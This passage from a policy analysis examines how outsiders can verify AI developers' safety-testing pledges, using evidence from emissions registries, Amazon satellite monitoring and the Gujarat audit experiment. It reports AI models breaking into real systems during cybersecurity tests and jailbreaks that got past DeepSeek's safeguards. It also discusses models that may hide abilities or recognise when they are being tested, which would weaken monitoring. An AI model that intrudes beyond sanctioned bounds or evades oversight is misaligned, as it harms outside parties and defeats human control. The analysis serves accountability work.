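The parallel trends assumption is also hard to believe here. The leading signers were already testing and were building the most capable models. As those models became more dangerous, the signers gained reasons to test that developers further behind didn't yet have. Their testing would probably have grown faster than other companies' even without the Seoul pledge, and the estimate of the pledge's effect would wrongly include that difference.

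Imitation, by contrast, would make the pledge's effect look smaller than it is. Once the best-known developers publish tests for biological and cyber risks, customers and governments may come to expect them from everyone. If Alibaba Cloud or DeepSeek then began testing, the gap between signers and non-signers would shrink because the pledge had worked. Chinese authorities are already moving toward expecting such tests. China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 recommends regular safety testing, and a draft standard in Shanghai lists self-replication and help with biological weapons among the capabilities of concern. Neither is binding on these points, but both could lead non-signers to test more, and the Seoul pledge may or may not be part of the reason.

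New laws arrived in the same years, and they didn't affect both groups equally. The subtraction removes a law's effect only if the law increases testing by the same amount in both groups. The European Union's obligations for developers of general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, along with a voluntary code of practice that calls for evaluations of severe risks. Four of the seven Seoul signers signed the whole code, and xAI signed its safety chapter. Meta refused, and none of the three Chinese companies took a public position. California's SB 53 now requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments when they release a new frontier model, and New York and Illinois have passed similar rules. Most of the Seoul signers are American companies with strong reasons to follow these laws, so any extra testing since 2025 could come from the laws, the pledge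 or both.

A researcher could also compare the original sixteen companies with the four that joined in February 2025, but only over the nine months before those four joined. Two of the four had published frameworks by March, so those two had almost certainly started work before they signed. The same problem arises with the companies that improved their climate management before announcing a target.

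Researchers could still adapt the bank study's third comparison by comparing different kinds of testing within each developer. The White House pledge named particular risks, such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and self-replication. If the pledge changed behaviour, testing for those risks should have grown faster than testing for risks it left out. This comparison would control for anything that increased all of a developer's testing, such as a larger safety budget. It would work badly if governments had chosen the listed risks because developers were already worried about them, and the early tests for weapons and cyberattacks suggest that developers were.

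## Checking company reports against independent measurements

AI developers supply most of the evidence on whether they test their models. Companies in other industries also report on themselves, but researchers can sometimes check those reports against fuel records or satellite images.

A company's report can mislead without containing a false number. Suppose the power stations that a company owned in 2000 emitted 10 million tonnes of carbon dioxide that year and 11 million in 2005. The company could still truthfully report a reduction in any of these ways:

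| What the company does | What it can truthfully report |
|---|---|
| Chooses which project to report | One plant became more efficient and emits 0.3 million tonnes less. |
| Changes the boundary | It sold a plant that emits 2 million tonnes, so the plants it still owns emit only 9 million. |
| Moves the baseline | It had expected to emit 12 million tonnes in 2005, so it "avoided" 1 million. |
| Reports only in good years | Emissions dipped in the mild winter of 2003, the one year it filed a report. |

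When a company sells a power plant, the plant's emissions no longer count toward the company's total, even if the plant goes on burning just as much coal. *‘Unrig the data.’ How utilities embellish carbon cuts* (Storrow, 2021) gives the example of American Electric Power, which in 2017 sold the Gavin plant in Ohio, one of the largest coal-fired power plants in the United States. Reporting only in good years has much the same effect as the "disappeared" emissions targets that Jiang and colleagues found.

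### Utilities' reports and their fuel records

The US government's voluntary 1605(b) registry let companies choose whether to report emissions cuts for the whole company or for single projects. They could measure a cut against a past year or against a hypothetical baseline, their own estimate of what they would otherwise have emitted. The Energy Information Administration's *Voluntary Reporting of Greenhouse Gases 2000* (2002) counts 222 companies and other organisations that reported 1,882 projects for that year. Only 100 of them filed a report on the whole organisation. The 222 organisations together claimed cuts of 187 million tonnes from sources they owned or leased, and measured about four fifths of that against a hypothetical baseline.

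Kim and Lyon (2011), in *Strategic environmental disclosure*, compared electric utilities' reported cuts with their actual emissions. They could do this because utilities also have to report how much fuel they burn to the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission. A follow-up paper, Kim and Lyon (2014), in *Greenwash vs. Brownwash*, sets out the calculation, which amounts to:

CO₂ = 3.7 × (F₁c₁ + F₂c₂ + …)

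F is the heat content of each fuel burned, and c is the carbon that fuel contains per unit of heat. The factor 3.7 converts carbon to carbon dioxide. Coal contains 25.97 million tonnes of carbon per quadrillion British thermal units (Btu), and natural gas contains 14.47 million. A utility that burns 0.1 quadrillion Btu of coal therefore emits about 9.6 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, compared with 5.4 million for gas with the same heat content. Utilities had no practical way to capture carbon at the time, so nearly all the carbon in the fuel went into the air.

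The fuel figures are independent of the registry, but they also come from the utilities. They are still much more credible than the registry reports because a company officer has to certify them, an outside accountant has to check them, and false figures can bring heavy penalties. The registry had none of these safeguards.

As a group, the participating utilities reported reductions while their emissions rose, whereas emissions fell at the utilities that didn't take part. The University of Michigan's *Power companies turn on the greenwash* (2007) describes an earlier version of the study, which examined 550 reports and found that the company's emissions had increased in 323 cases (59%). Lyon said at the time that "the problem is not that companies are lying" but that they were taking advantage of lax rules.

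This invented company shows how selective reporting can produce the gap:

| Millions of tonnes | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plant A, upgraded | 4.0 | 3.7 | −0.3 |
| Plant B, running for more hours | 6.0 | 7.0 | +1.0 |
| Whole company | 10.0 | 10.7 | +0.7 |

If the company reports only the upgrade, it claims a cut of 0.3 million tonnes, which the upgrade did produce. Kim and Lyon (2014) measure exaggeration as (R − A) / R, where R is the reported cut and A is the actual one, so an accurate report scores zero. Here the actual cut is −0.7 million tonnes (an increase), so the score is (0.3 + 0.7) / 0.3, or about 3.3.

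The right baseline for measuring a project's effect is what the company would otherwise have emitted. A utility could fairly argue that demand for electricity was growing and that its emissions would have risen even more without the upgrade. The registry allowed companies to use this baseline, but it let each company estimate its own, and nobody checked the estimates. Rising emissions therefore don't prove that a reported project was worthless, but they do show that readers couldn't use the reports to tell whether a company was emitting less. Growth is also not a full defense of the registry, since Kim and Lyon found that taking part had no significant effect on carbon intensity, a measure that allows for growth.

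Companies also reported smaller cuts than they had made, which Kim and Lyon call "brownwash". Many of the 54 participating utilities in the 2014 paper, which covers 1995 to 2003, did this. Growing companies, which need permits to expand, tended to exaggerate their cuts. Companies in deregulated markets tended to understate theirs, especially when profits were low, perhaps because shareholders might see environmental spending as waste. An AI developer could similarly do more testing than it publishes.

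The Department of Energy changed the rules in 2006 to require company-wide reporting, which would have stopped utilities from reporting only their best projects. The registry closed to new reports in 2011, when its funding was cut.

### Satellites and the Soy Moratorium

The Amazon Soy Moratorium was a pledge that outsiders could check without relying on companies' own reports. In 2006 Greenpeace linked three American commodity traders to the destruction of large areas of the Amazon. Within months, the trade associations whose members bought 90% of the region's soy promised not to buy any grown on land cleared after July 2006, a cut-off date later moved to July 2008.

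Each year a working group of traders, environmental groups and government agencies commissioned maps of soy fields and compared them with the government's satellite record of forest clearing. The group then used a public register of rural properties to match violations to farms, and gave traders a list of the farms they couldn't buy from.

*Brazil's Soy Moratorium* (Gibbs, Rausch and colleagues, 2015) measured how much of the new soy land in the Amazon came from clearing forest. The share fell from nearly 30% in the two years before the pledge to about 1% by 2014, although the area planted with soy there had grown by 1.3 million hectares. In the Cerrado, the neighbouring savanna and woodland that the pledge didn't cover, 11–23% of each year's new soy land still came from native vegetation between 2007 and 2013.

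This is strong evidence of follow-through, but the pledge covered only the field where soy grew, not the rest of the farm. A farmer could clear forest for another use and still sell soy from older fields. Gibbs and colleagues found at least 627 soy farms in the state of Mato Grosso that had illegally cleared forest during the moratorium, while traders had blocked only 115 for breaking it. The traders had kept their promise, but shoppers would have been wrong to assume that "deforestation-free soy" came from farms that cleared no forest.

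The 1% figure doesn't measure the pledge's effect either. Forest clearing in the Brazilian Amazon fell by 84% between 2004 and 2012, and the fall began before the pledge. During those years, the government was also creating reserves, fining offenders and restricting credit.

In *Brazil's Amazon Soy Moratorium reduced deforestation*, Heilmayr, Rausch and colleagues (2020) estimated the pledge's effect with a triple difference, the method Sastry and colleagues used for banks. They placed a point every two kilometres across the region and used satellite maps to see whether and when each forested point was cleared between 2002 and 2016. The main analysis covers 279,360 points and compares clearing before and after 2006, in the Amazon and the Cerrado, and on land that does and doesn't suit soy. If the pledge worked, clearing should have fallen most on soy-suitable land in the Amazon.

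| Change in the yearly rate of clearing after 2006 | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| Soy-suitable land relative to other land, in the Amazon | −0.98 |
| Soy-suitable land relative to other land, in the Cerrado | −0.42 |
| Triple difference, estimated from all points together | −0.66 |

(Subtracting the second row from the first gives −0.56. The triple difference isn't identical because the researchers fitted each model separately, with control variables.)

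The fall in clearing in the Cerrado can't be a direct result of the moratorium, so a simple comparison within the Amazon would have overstated the pledge's effect. The triple difference implies that the moratorium reduced clearing on soy-suitable land by 35% and saved about 18,000 square kilometres of forest in ten years, give or take 9,000. Even the bottom of that range is a large effect for a voluntary pledge, though the moratorium explains only about a quarter of the fall in clearing on that land. The groups followed similar trends before 2006, which makes the estimate more believable.

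The effect also depended on monitoring. Heilmayr and colleagues found no significant effect in places that the working group didn't monitor and where farms weren't on the property register. Where farms were both monitored and registered, clearing fell by 1.53 percentage points a year. Some of that difference may be because the group monitored municipalities that already grew a lot of soy, where there was more clearing to prevent. But the difference would also be expected if farmers complied only where they could be caught.

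### Did the clearing just move elsewhere?

If farmers stopped clearing the Amazon and cleared other land instead, the pledge saved less than it appears. Displacement could also distort the estimate itself, because extra clearing in the comparison area would make the Amazon look better. Heilmayr and colleagues checked four possibilities:

| Possible displacement | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
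| Soy growers move across the boundary into the Cerrado | Soy-suitable Cerrado land near the Amazon with similar land farther away | No relative increase nearby |
| Soy takes over pasture and ranchers clear new forest | The main analysis again, using only land that didn't become soy | No significant increase |
| Farmers clear land where nobody is monitoring | Unmonitored parts of the Amazon with the Cerrado | No relative increase |
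| Soy farmers clear more of their land for other uses | Non-soy clearing on soy farms in the Amazon and the Cerrado | No significant increase |

These results are good evidence against nearby displacement. They can't rule out displacement to distant places, such as another soy-exporting country, because a change in world prices could spread the extra clearing too thinly to detect. The 18,000 square kilometres is therefore an estimate of forest saved in the Amazon, and the worldwide saving could be smaller.

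### The traders leave

The moratorium was still in force in 2025, but Mato Grosso and other big soy states had passed laws removing tax benefits from companies that applied stricter rules than Brazilian law, and the country's antitrust agency was investigating whether the traders were acting as a cartel. Most traders withdrew in early 2026 (Rausch, Reis and colleagues, *The Rise and Fall of Brazil's Soy Moratorium*). In August, Brazil's Supreme Court upheld the state laws but ruled that the moratorium was constitutional (Sá Pessoa, 2026, *Brazil Supreme Court upholds laws that led to downfall of Amazon soy moratorium*). The ruling also ended the antitrust case (O Tempo, 2026, *STF extingue todos os processos sobre Moratória da Soja na Justiça e no Cade*). The traders' association welcomed the decision but referred to the moratorium in the past tense.

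The withdrawal allows a new test. If the moratorium was holding back clearing, clearing should now rise on soy-suitable Amazon land relative to the other three groups of land. The same satellites are still collecting data, and researchers can state this prediction before they see the results.

So far, clearing has fallen. Ritchie (2026) reports in *Deforestation in the Brazilian Amazon falls to its lowest year on record* that about 3,300 square kilometres of the Amazon were cleared between August 2025 and July 2026, the least since records began in 1988. *Brasil alcança menores taxas de desmatamento da série histórica na Amazônia e no Cerrado*, from Brazil's space agency, INPE, reports a fall of 41.8% in the Amazon and 23.8% in the Cerrado.

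These totals show no sign of a rebound, but they are a weak test. The traders left about halfway through that year, and the totals include land unsuitable for soy. Farmers also need time to buy and clear land, and may wait to see whether a new pact replaces the old one. Some may have started clearing early because they expected the moratorium to collapse, which would make any rise after January look smaller than it was.

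Rausch and colleagues project that ending the moratorium will raise clearing over ten years from 1.6 million hectares to 3 million, an increase of 1.4 million hectares (14,000 square kilometres). They add the old estimate of the moratorium's effect, 0.66 percentage points, to a recent clearing rate of about 0.65%, which roughly doubles the rate. If the moratorium instead prevented a fixed 35% of clearing, ending it would raise the total to about 2.5 million hectares, an increase of 0.9 million. The smaller increase seems more plausible, because the old estimate comes from a decade when the clearing rate on soy-suitable Amazon land was about 1.1% a year, and the same effect in percentage points is probably too large for today's lower rate.

 

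One of the study's six authors works for WWF-Brazil and another for Greenpeace Brazil. Both groups went to court to defend the pact, so it would be especially useful for independent researchers to repeat the triple-difference analysis.

### What could play the satellite's part for AI

Satellites observe every farm, whether or not its owner agrees, and their archive goes back to before companies pledged not to buy soy from cleared land. Cleared forest in those images is direct evidence about that pledge. The nearest equivalent for AI is an outsider testing a released model. Such a test shows what the model can do and how well its safeguards hold, but not whether the developer ran a similar test before release.

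| | Satellite images of forest | Outside tests of AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Do observers need permission? | No | Not if the model's weights are public. Often, if they aren't |
| Do they cover non-signers? | Yes | Yes, once a model is available |
| Can observers look back in time? | Yes, through the archive | Only if the old model still exists and they can get it |
| Do they show whether the company kept its promise? | Largely | Only indirectly |

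Outside tests are most useful where a developer has published little. In September 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation published an evaluation of models from DeepSeek, which hadn't signed the Seoul pledge. DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, so the testers could run the models themselves. When they used a common technique for getting round safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models in the comparison. The result shows that the safeguards were weak, but not whether DeepSeek had tested them before release.

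An outside result can differ from the developer's without either being false. In December 2024, OpenAI said its o3 model had solved more than 25% of the problems in FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics test. Epoch AI, the research group that built the test, tried the released model the following April and got about 10%. The released model differed from the version OpenAI had tested, and OpenAI may also have used more computing power and a different set of problems. This resembles the utilities' choice of projects, since a developer can report a true score from conditions that most users will never see. With dangerous capabilities, the temptation is to report low scores, because they make the developer look safer.

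Governments have also tested models before release. The British and American AI safety institutes did this with an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024, with Anthropic's cooperation. Early access makes it possible to date a test reliably, because the outside tester knows when it ran the test. But the developer can refuse access or offer it late. Google gave the British institute no access to Gemini 2.5 Pro before release.

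Without early access, outsiders usually see only the finished product, with its safeguards switched on. If the model refuses to answer a question about weapons, they may be unable to tell whether it lacks the knowledge or the safeguards are blocking the answer. Developers' terms of use may also forbid outsiders from trying to bypass the safeguards to find out. Testing a released model also can't show when the developer ran its internal tests. A developer could help by publishing a digital fingerprint of its test results before release and the results themselves later. Anyone could then confirm that the results file existed when the fingerprint was published, but not that the tests were done well.

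### Testing watermarks directly

The White House pledge on watermarking is much easier to check, because the product contains the evidence. A researcher can generate a few hundred images with a company's public tool and check them for a visible label, identifying information in the file, or a hidden watermark. The researcher can then crop or compress the images, as people do when they share them, and check again.

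On Wang and colleagues' scorecard, the eight signatories whose models make images or sound earned 27 of 32 points (84%) for watermarking, based on what they had published. Testing their products could show whether the watermarks are there.

Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig (2025), in *Missing the Mark*, examined 50 widely used AI image generators and found that only a minority had adequate watermarking. This is consistent with the scorecard, because most of those products came from companies outside the pledge, and the researchers judged them against the requirements of European law. The finding suggests that evaluators shouldn't assume a product has a watermark just because a company in the industry has announced one.

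Outsiders often need a company's permission to check for hidden watermarks, because only the company's own detector can read them. If the company keeps the detector private, an outsider can't distinguish an unmarked image from one with a hidden mark. A company that wants credit for hidden watermarks should let outsiders use the detector.

### Cybersecurity tests that reached real systems

Accidents exposed some internal tests in 2026. Anthropic disclosed four incidents between July and September in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The company explained in its September report, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, that the models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. British government testers reported a separate incident. Meta and Google also confirmed that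 their models had entered real companies' systems during tests, according to CNN in August and The Indian Express in September.

These disclosures are unusually good evidence that the three developers were testing for cyber capabilities, since no company would invent an embarrassing break-in to look diligent. The companies whose systems the models entered may also have records of the break-ins, which could show when a test took place without relying on the developer. The incidents are equally good evidence that the testing was poorly contained. The tests harmed or endangered outsiders, although pledges to test for dangerous capabilities are meant to protect the public.

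Incidents in which a cybersecurity test goes wrong provide little evidence about the rest of the pledge. They don't show that the developer tested for biological risks, or that it finished testing before release. No one can use them to compare how much developers test either, because a well-contained test leaves no trace outside the company.

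## Auditors, reviewers and insiders

For most capability tests, only people with inside access, such as auditors, invited reviewers and staff, can say what happened. Many of them depend on the company for fees, access or a salary, which can affect what they report.

### The Gujarat audit experiment

The best evidence on how to get honest audits comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year experiment with the state's pollution regulator to test whether auditors would report more honestly if the plants they audited no longer chose and paid them (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

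Under a court-ordered scheme dating from 1996, highly polluting plants had to file one of these audits every year. Each plant hired a private audit firm, which visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured the pollution, and sent its report to the plant and the regulator. On paper, the scheme had strong safeguards. Auditors had to renew their certificates every two years, couldn't audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for false reports.

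Prices suggested that many auditors weren't doing proper audits. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) on average, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant in the study, cost about 40,000. Auditors could charge less if they skipped the measurements, and lenient ones could expect more business.

The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. About half of them, chosen at random, came under new rules:

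| | Usual arrangement | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The plant, at whatever price it agreed | A central fund, at a flat 45,000 rupees in the first year |
| Who checked the auditor | Almost nobody | Engineering colleges, which repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning |
| Reward for accuracy | None | In the second year, 35,000 to 52,500 rupees, depending on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat readings |

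The new rules were assigned to plants at random, so the two groups should have been alike beforehand, even in ways nobody measured. Most studies of voluntary pledges can't rule out selection this way.

Towards the end of the second year, the colleges also took repeat readings at plants under the usual arrangement, which showed that many of the audits there were false. Auditors reported that 7% of these plants exceeded the legal limit for airborne particles, but the repeat readings showed that 59% did. Auditors also reported a suspiciously large number of readings just under the limit.

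| | Usual arrangement | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Readings that auditors falsely reported as within the limit, all pollutants | 29% | About 5% |
| Particle readings just under the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Particle readings just under the limit, according to the repeat readings | 19% | 14% |

The new rules removed about four fifths of the false reports of compliance, mainly by changing how auditors behaved rather than by attracting more honest ones. Audit firms that worked under both sets of rules at once were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit at plants under the new rules than at plants under the old ones.

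About six months after the last audits, a separate survey found that plants under the new rules also polluted less than the others. Their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary), mostly because of a fall in water pollution. The share of readings within the limit barely rose, because the cuts came from the dirtiest plants, many of which were still over the limit afterwards. Those plants had the most to lose from an honest audit. The regulator threatened to close a plant or cut off its power more than 70% of the time when it found a reading more than ten times the limit, but less than 10% of the time when the reading was under one and a half times the limit.

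The evidence for more honest reporting is stronger than the evidence for lower pollution, because much of the estimated fall in pollution depends on a few extremely dirty plants under the usual arrangement. Capping the most extreme 1% of readings roughly halves the estimate, to 0.11. Duflo and colleagues had good reason not to cap the readings, since those plants had polluted heavily before.

The experiment tested the new rules as a package, so it can't show how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped. The rules also probably work better together. Without repeat readings, a higher fee might have raised auditors' income without making their reports more accurate, and repeat readings would have mattered less if plants could still hire the most lenient auditor.

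### What AI audits could copy

| Part of the Gujarat system | Could it work for AI? |
|---|---|
| An outsider assigns the auditor | Yes, though few groups have the skills, and each assignment would have to last long enough for the auditor to learn the developer's systems |
| A common fund pays a flat fee | Yes. Developers could pay into it in proportion to their size |
| A second team repeats some of the measurements | Yes for capability tests, but not for a general judgement that risk is low |
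| Accuracy earns a bonus | Only where a repeat measurement shows what the right answer was |
| A regulator punishes bad results | Not under a voluntary pledge |

The first two changes concern money and contracts, so they would be the easiest to apply to AI audits. In every audit market Duflo and colleagues knew of, the audited company hired its own auditor, so an AI scheme in which developers didn't hire theirs would be unusual in any industry.

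Repeat readings require something definite to measure. In Gujarat, both teams sampled the same chimney or drain for the same pollutants with the same equipment. An AI model is in one respect easier to recheck than a factory, because a saved copy of the model stays the same, while a plant's pollution can change between visits. But a capability test also depends on elicitation, meaning how well the testers draw out what the model can do. If an auditor reports that a model completes 20% of a set of hacking tasks, and a second team gets the same model to complete 60%, the first result was too low. If the second team also gets 20%, either the model is weak or both teams tested it badly.

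Broader claims about safety are harder still to check. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature for the risk that people lose control of AI. Companies don't make standard claims about that risk that an auditor could prove or disprove, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model would try to undermine human control. This is a strong objection to certifying that a model is safe, but a much weaker one to certifying that a developer ran particular biological tests before a particular date, because an auditor can check that in the test logs. Auditors could therefore already check much of the follow-through on testing pledges, though they can't yet say with confidence whether the tests were good enough.

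The regulator's power to punish is the hardest part of the Gujarat system to copy. The plants that cut their pollution were the ones most likely to face severe penalties. About 10% of the plants in the study had had their power or water cut off at least once in the year before it began. An honest audit of a voluntary pledge would give the public better information, but the Gujarat results don't show that a developer would change its conduct in response.

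### What METR saw at Anthropic

METR's reviews of Anthropic are the AI reviews that outsiders know most about. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August with some passages removed, argues that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment, which means pursuing aims their developer didn't intend. Its reasons are that the models probably lack strong abilities to do harm undetected, that they are unlikely to be severely misaligned in ways nobody has noticed, and that safeguards would probably stop much of the harm if they were.

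Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that argument for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They read Anthropic's internal version of the report, which included material missing from the public one, but relied on that document alone. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or remove any part of it, but did neither. METR made minor changes after feedback from Anthropic but kept its conclusions.

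METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk was low as of July 2026. But METR attributed the low risk mainly to the models' limited capabilities, and much less to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

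A simplified calculation with invented figures shows why the reason matters. Suppose that a catastrophe requires a model that is capable of causing one, that would try to, and that gets past the safeguards:

risk = chance it is capable × chance it would try × chance the safeguards fail

| Invented case | Capable | Would try | Safeguards fail | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak model, poor safeguards | 1% | 20% | 50% | 0.1% |
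| Strong model, poor safeguards | 50% | 20% | 50% | 5% |
| Strong model, excellent safeguards | 50% | 20% | 1% | 0.1% |

The weak model with poor safeguards and the strong model with excellent ones carry the same low risk. If a developer builds the strong model but keeps the poor safeguards, the risk rises fiftyfold. A year without a catastrophe therefore doesn't show that safeguards worked. METR's conclusion was closest to the first row, so it is little evidence of how safe Anthropic's next models will be.

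It also makes capability tests more important, because if low capability is the main reason to think a model is safe, the tests have to be good enough to find high capability. In its own list of limitations, Anthropic says its models may have stronger hidden abilities than it believes, and may recognise more often than it believes that they are being tested.

Examples that appeared only in the internal version of the report led METR to think that one safeguard, Anthropic's monitoring of its models, was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A reader of the public report would therefore have been too confident in the monitoring, and a scorecard based on that report would have rated it too highly. One such case can't show how often public documents give too favourable a picture of a company, but it does show that they can, even when the company publishes a great deal.

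### Wider access and more redactions

Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had begun giving six METR staff company hardware, desks and nearly the same access to internal tools and systems as its own risk assessment team. The company also gave up any veto over METR's published risk analysis, according to Kanehiro Akinai (2026), writing in Japanese for the news site Nihon Jiji Shimbun.

In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considered the danger that AI could speed up AI research. This time METR saw a private version of the report and extensive unpublished data. It again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold by July. The disagreement matters for pledges because a developer that promises to act at a threshold also has to decide when a model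 has reached it.

The public still can't check most of METR's reasoning. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR was able to publish its main conclusions, and it had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether the findings depended on them. This is much better than a silent deletion, because readers know what kind of evidence they are taking on trust. But they still have to trust METR's interpretation of it, and METR acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence had more than one plausible reading.

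Some critics think this trust is misplaced. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is not, because it has too few staff and too many personal ties to the company, and because Anthropic can take away any authority METR has. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Gyges is right that the comparison makes the arrangement look stronger than it is, because a bank can't remove its supervisors.

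METR's record, however, doesn't look like that of a captured auditor. For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR saw unredacted drafts and other unpublished material, and in October 2025 it agreed with Anthropic's low estimate of risk. But in a May 2026 review, METR (2026) found that another of Anthropic's reports didn't adequately support its conclusion, and METR expected Anthropic to revise the public version. A second team exposed the Gujarat auditors' bias by repeating their measurements. Giving another group the same access as METR and comparing their conclusions could check for bias in the same way.

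Outside review can also turn up problems before the reviewer has read anything. In July 2026, Anthropic searched about 141,000 test transcripts and found three of its four cybersecurity break-ins. It found the fourth in August, in a further set of transcripts it came across while gathering material for METR, according to the company's report, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). That break-in dated from January, so Anthropic had missed it for more than half a year. The company then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. Nobody knows whether Anthropic would have found the fourth break-in without METR's review.

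### The White House commitment on audits

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed a pledge that could make outside audits routine. Amazon and Microsoft, which had signed both the 2023 White House pledge and the Seoul commitments, did not sign. The pledge is called the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, according to *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026). News reports usually call it the "Super Intelligence" accord, as in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026).

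The companies promised four layers of oversight: internal controls on their most advanced models, an internal team to monitor safety, an external auditor, and scrutiny by the board. The pledge is voluntary, but Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) reports that the pledge leaves open the possibility of turning these promises into law.

The September text set no dates. In December the companies agreed some with the administration's AI task force, and Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, lists them:

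| Deadline | What each company promised | Could an outsider check it? |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Only if the company describes the team |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | Yes, if the company or the auditor announces it |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | Yes |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | Only if the company publishes them |
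| 31 January 2027 | Aim for independent board members to meet and check whether the company is complying | Hardly. A company can miss the meeting and still have aimed to hold it |

These dates make the pledge easier to follow up than the 2023 one, but a company could meet the audit deadline by signing a contract. Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. None of the five deadlines requires publishing an audit or mentions capability tests. The standards are also internal, so an auditor may be checking a company against rules it wrote itself.

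The deadlines also leave open whether the auditors will be independent. Each company is to hire its own auditor, which suggests it will choose and pay that auditor, as the plants in Gujarat did under the usual arrangement. The task force could still avoid this by approving a list of auditors, assigning them, or collecting the fees in a common fund. It could also decide in advance what an auditor may publish and whether the company can remove anything.

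Supporters see the pledge as a practical way to earn public trust. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, stressed the need to build confidence that the technology works as intended and pointed to several layers of auditing and controls. Londono, writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, considers the pledge in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation, though it leaves other questions about governing advanced AI unanswered. A voluntary scheme can also start within months, and companies can change its standards quickly as the science of testing improves.

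Critics doubt that companies will be strict with themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves". The Gujarat results support the critics' doubt when companies hire their own auditors. Plants there chose and paid their auditors, who falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit even though they could lose their certificates for false reports.

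AI auditors may have more to lose from a false report than a small audit firm in Surat does, because there are few of them and journalists would cover it heavily. Duflo and colleagues accept that reputation works better in a market with only a few auditors, but they think recent American experience shows that even a very concentrated market can't keep reports reliable without oversight. The commitment will probably lead to more inspection, but an auditor's approval isn't strong evidence unless someone other than the company controls the auditor's appointment and pay.

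Even if all six companies hire auditors on time, that wouldn't show that the pledge was the reason. Amodei had promised embedded outside evaluators before Anthropic signed, so the pledge can't explain that decision. Companies that had no comparable arrangement in September will provide better evidence of the pledge's effect.

### What participants say about their reasons

Audits can show what a company did, but rarely why. Researchers can ask the people who made the decision for their reasons, which can be directly relevant to the pledge effect.

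Durand, Petticrew and colleagues interviewed 50 people for a 2015 study of England's Responsibility Deal, the food and health pledges under which the fall in salt intake seems to have slowed. The interviewees included people from companies that had signed, people from companies that hadn't, and people who ran the scheme. Signers said they had joined largely to show social responsibility and improve their reputation. Many of their pledges covered work already under way or planned, which suggests that the deal added little. That fits the analysis of signers' progress reports, in which more than a third of the actions had clearly begun before the deal. The two sources aren't fully independent, though, because both rely heavily on what companies chose to say about themselves.

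Interviewees can be biased in either direction. An executive may credit a pledge to please the government that arranged it, or deny that it mattered in order to make the company look as if it needed no prompting. Interviewees can usually describe what was said in a meeting they attended, but they are guessing when they say what would have happened without the pledge. For example, a bank executive might honestly report that the bank turned down a coal loan because of its net-zero pledge. But members of the Net-Zero Banking Alliance didn't cut lending to the sectors they targeted noticeably more than other banks did, so unless the loan was exceptional, the bank would probably have turned it down anyway.

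Company surveys have similar problems. AI developers that answer the Future of Life Institute's questionnaire know that their answers will affect a public grade, and those that expect to look bad can decline to reply. Answers that make a company look worse are more believable because the company has less reason to invent them. For example, in the European Commission survey that Harrison cites, most industry respondents admitted that they valued voluntary agreements mainly as a way to avoid or delay regulation.

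Staff accounts can reveal what a company would leave out of a survey. The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that OpenAI had squeezed its safety tests of GPT-4o into a week to meet a launch date, and that some of the safety team felt pressured to rush. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that people testing OpenAI's newer models had only days for work that had previously taken months. OpenAI denied cutting corners on GPT-4o and attributed the later change to more efficient testing. If the staff were right, OpenAI would get full credit on a scorecard for tests that were too rushed to find much.

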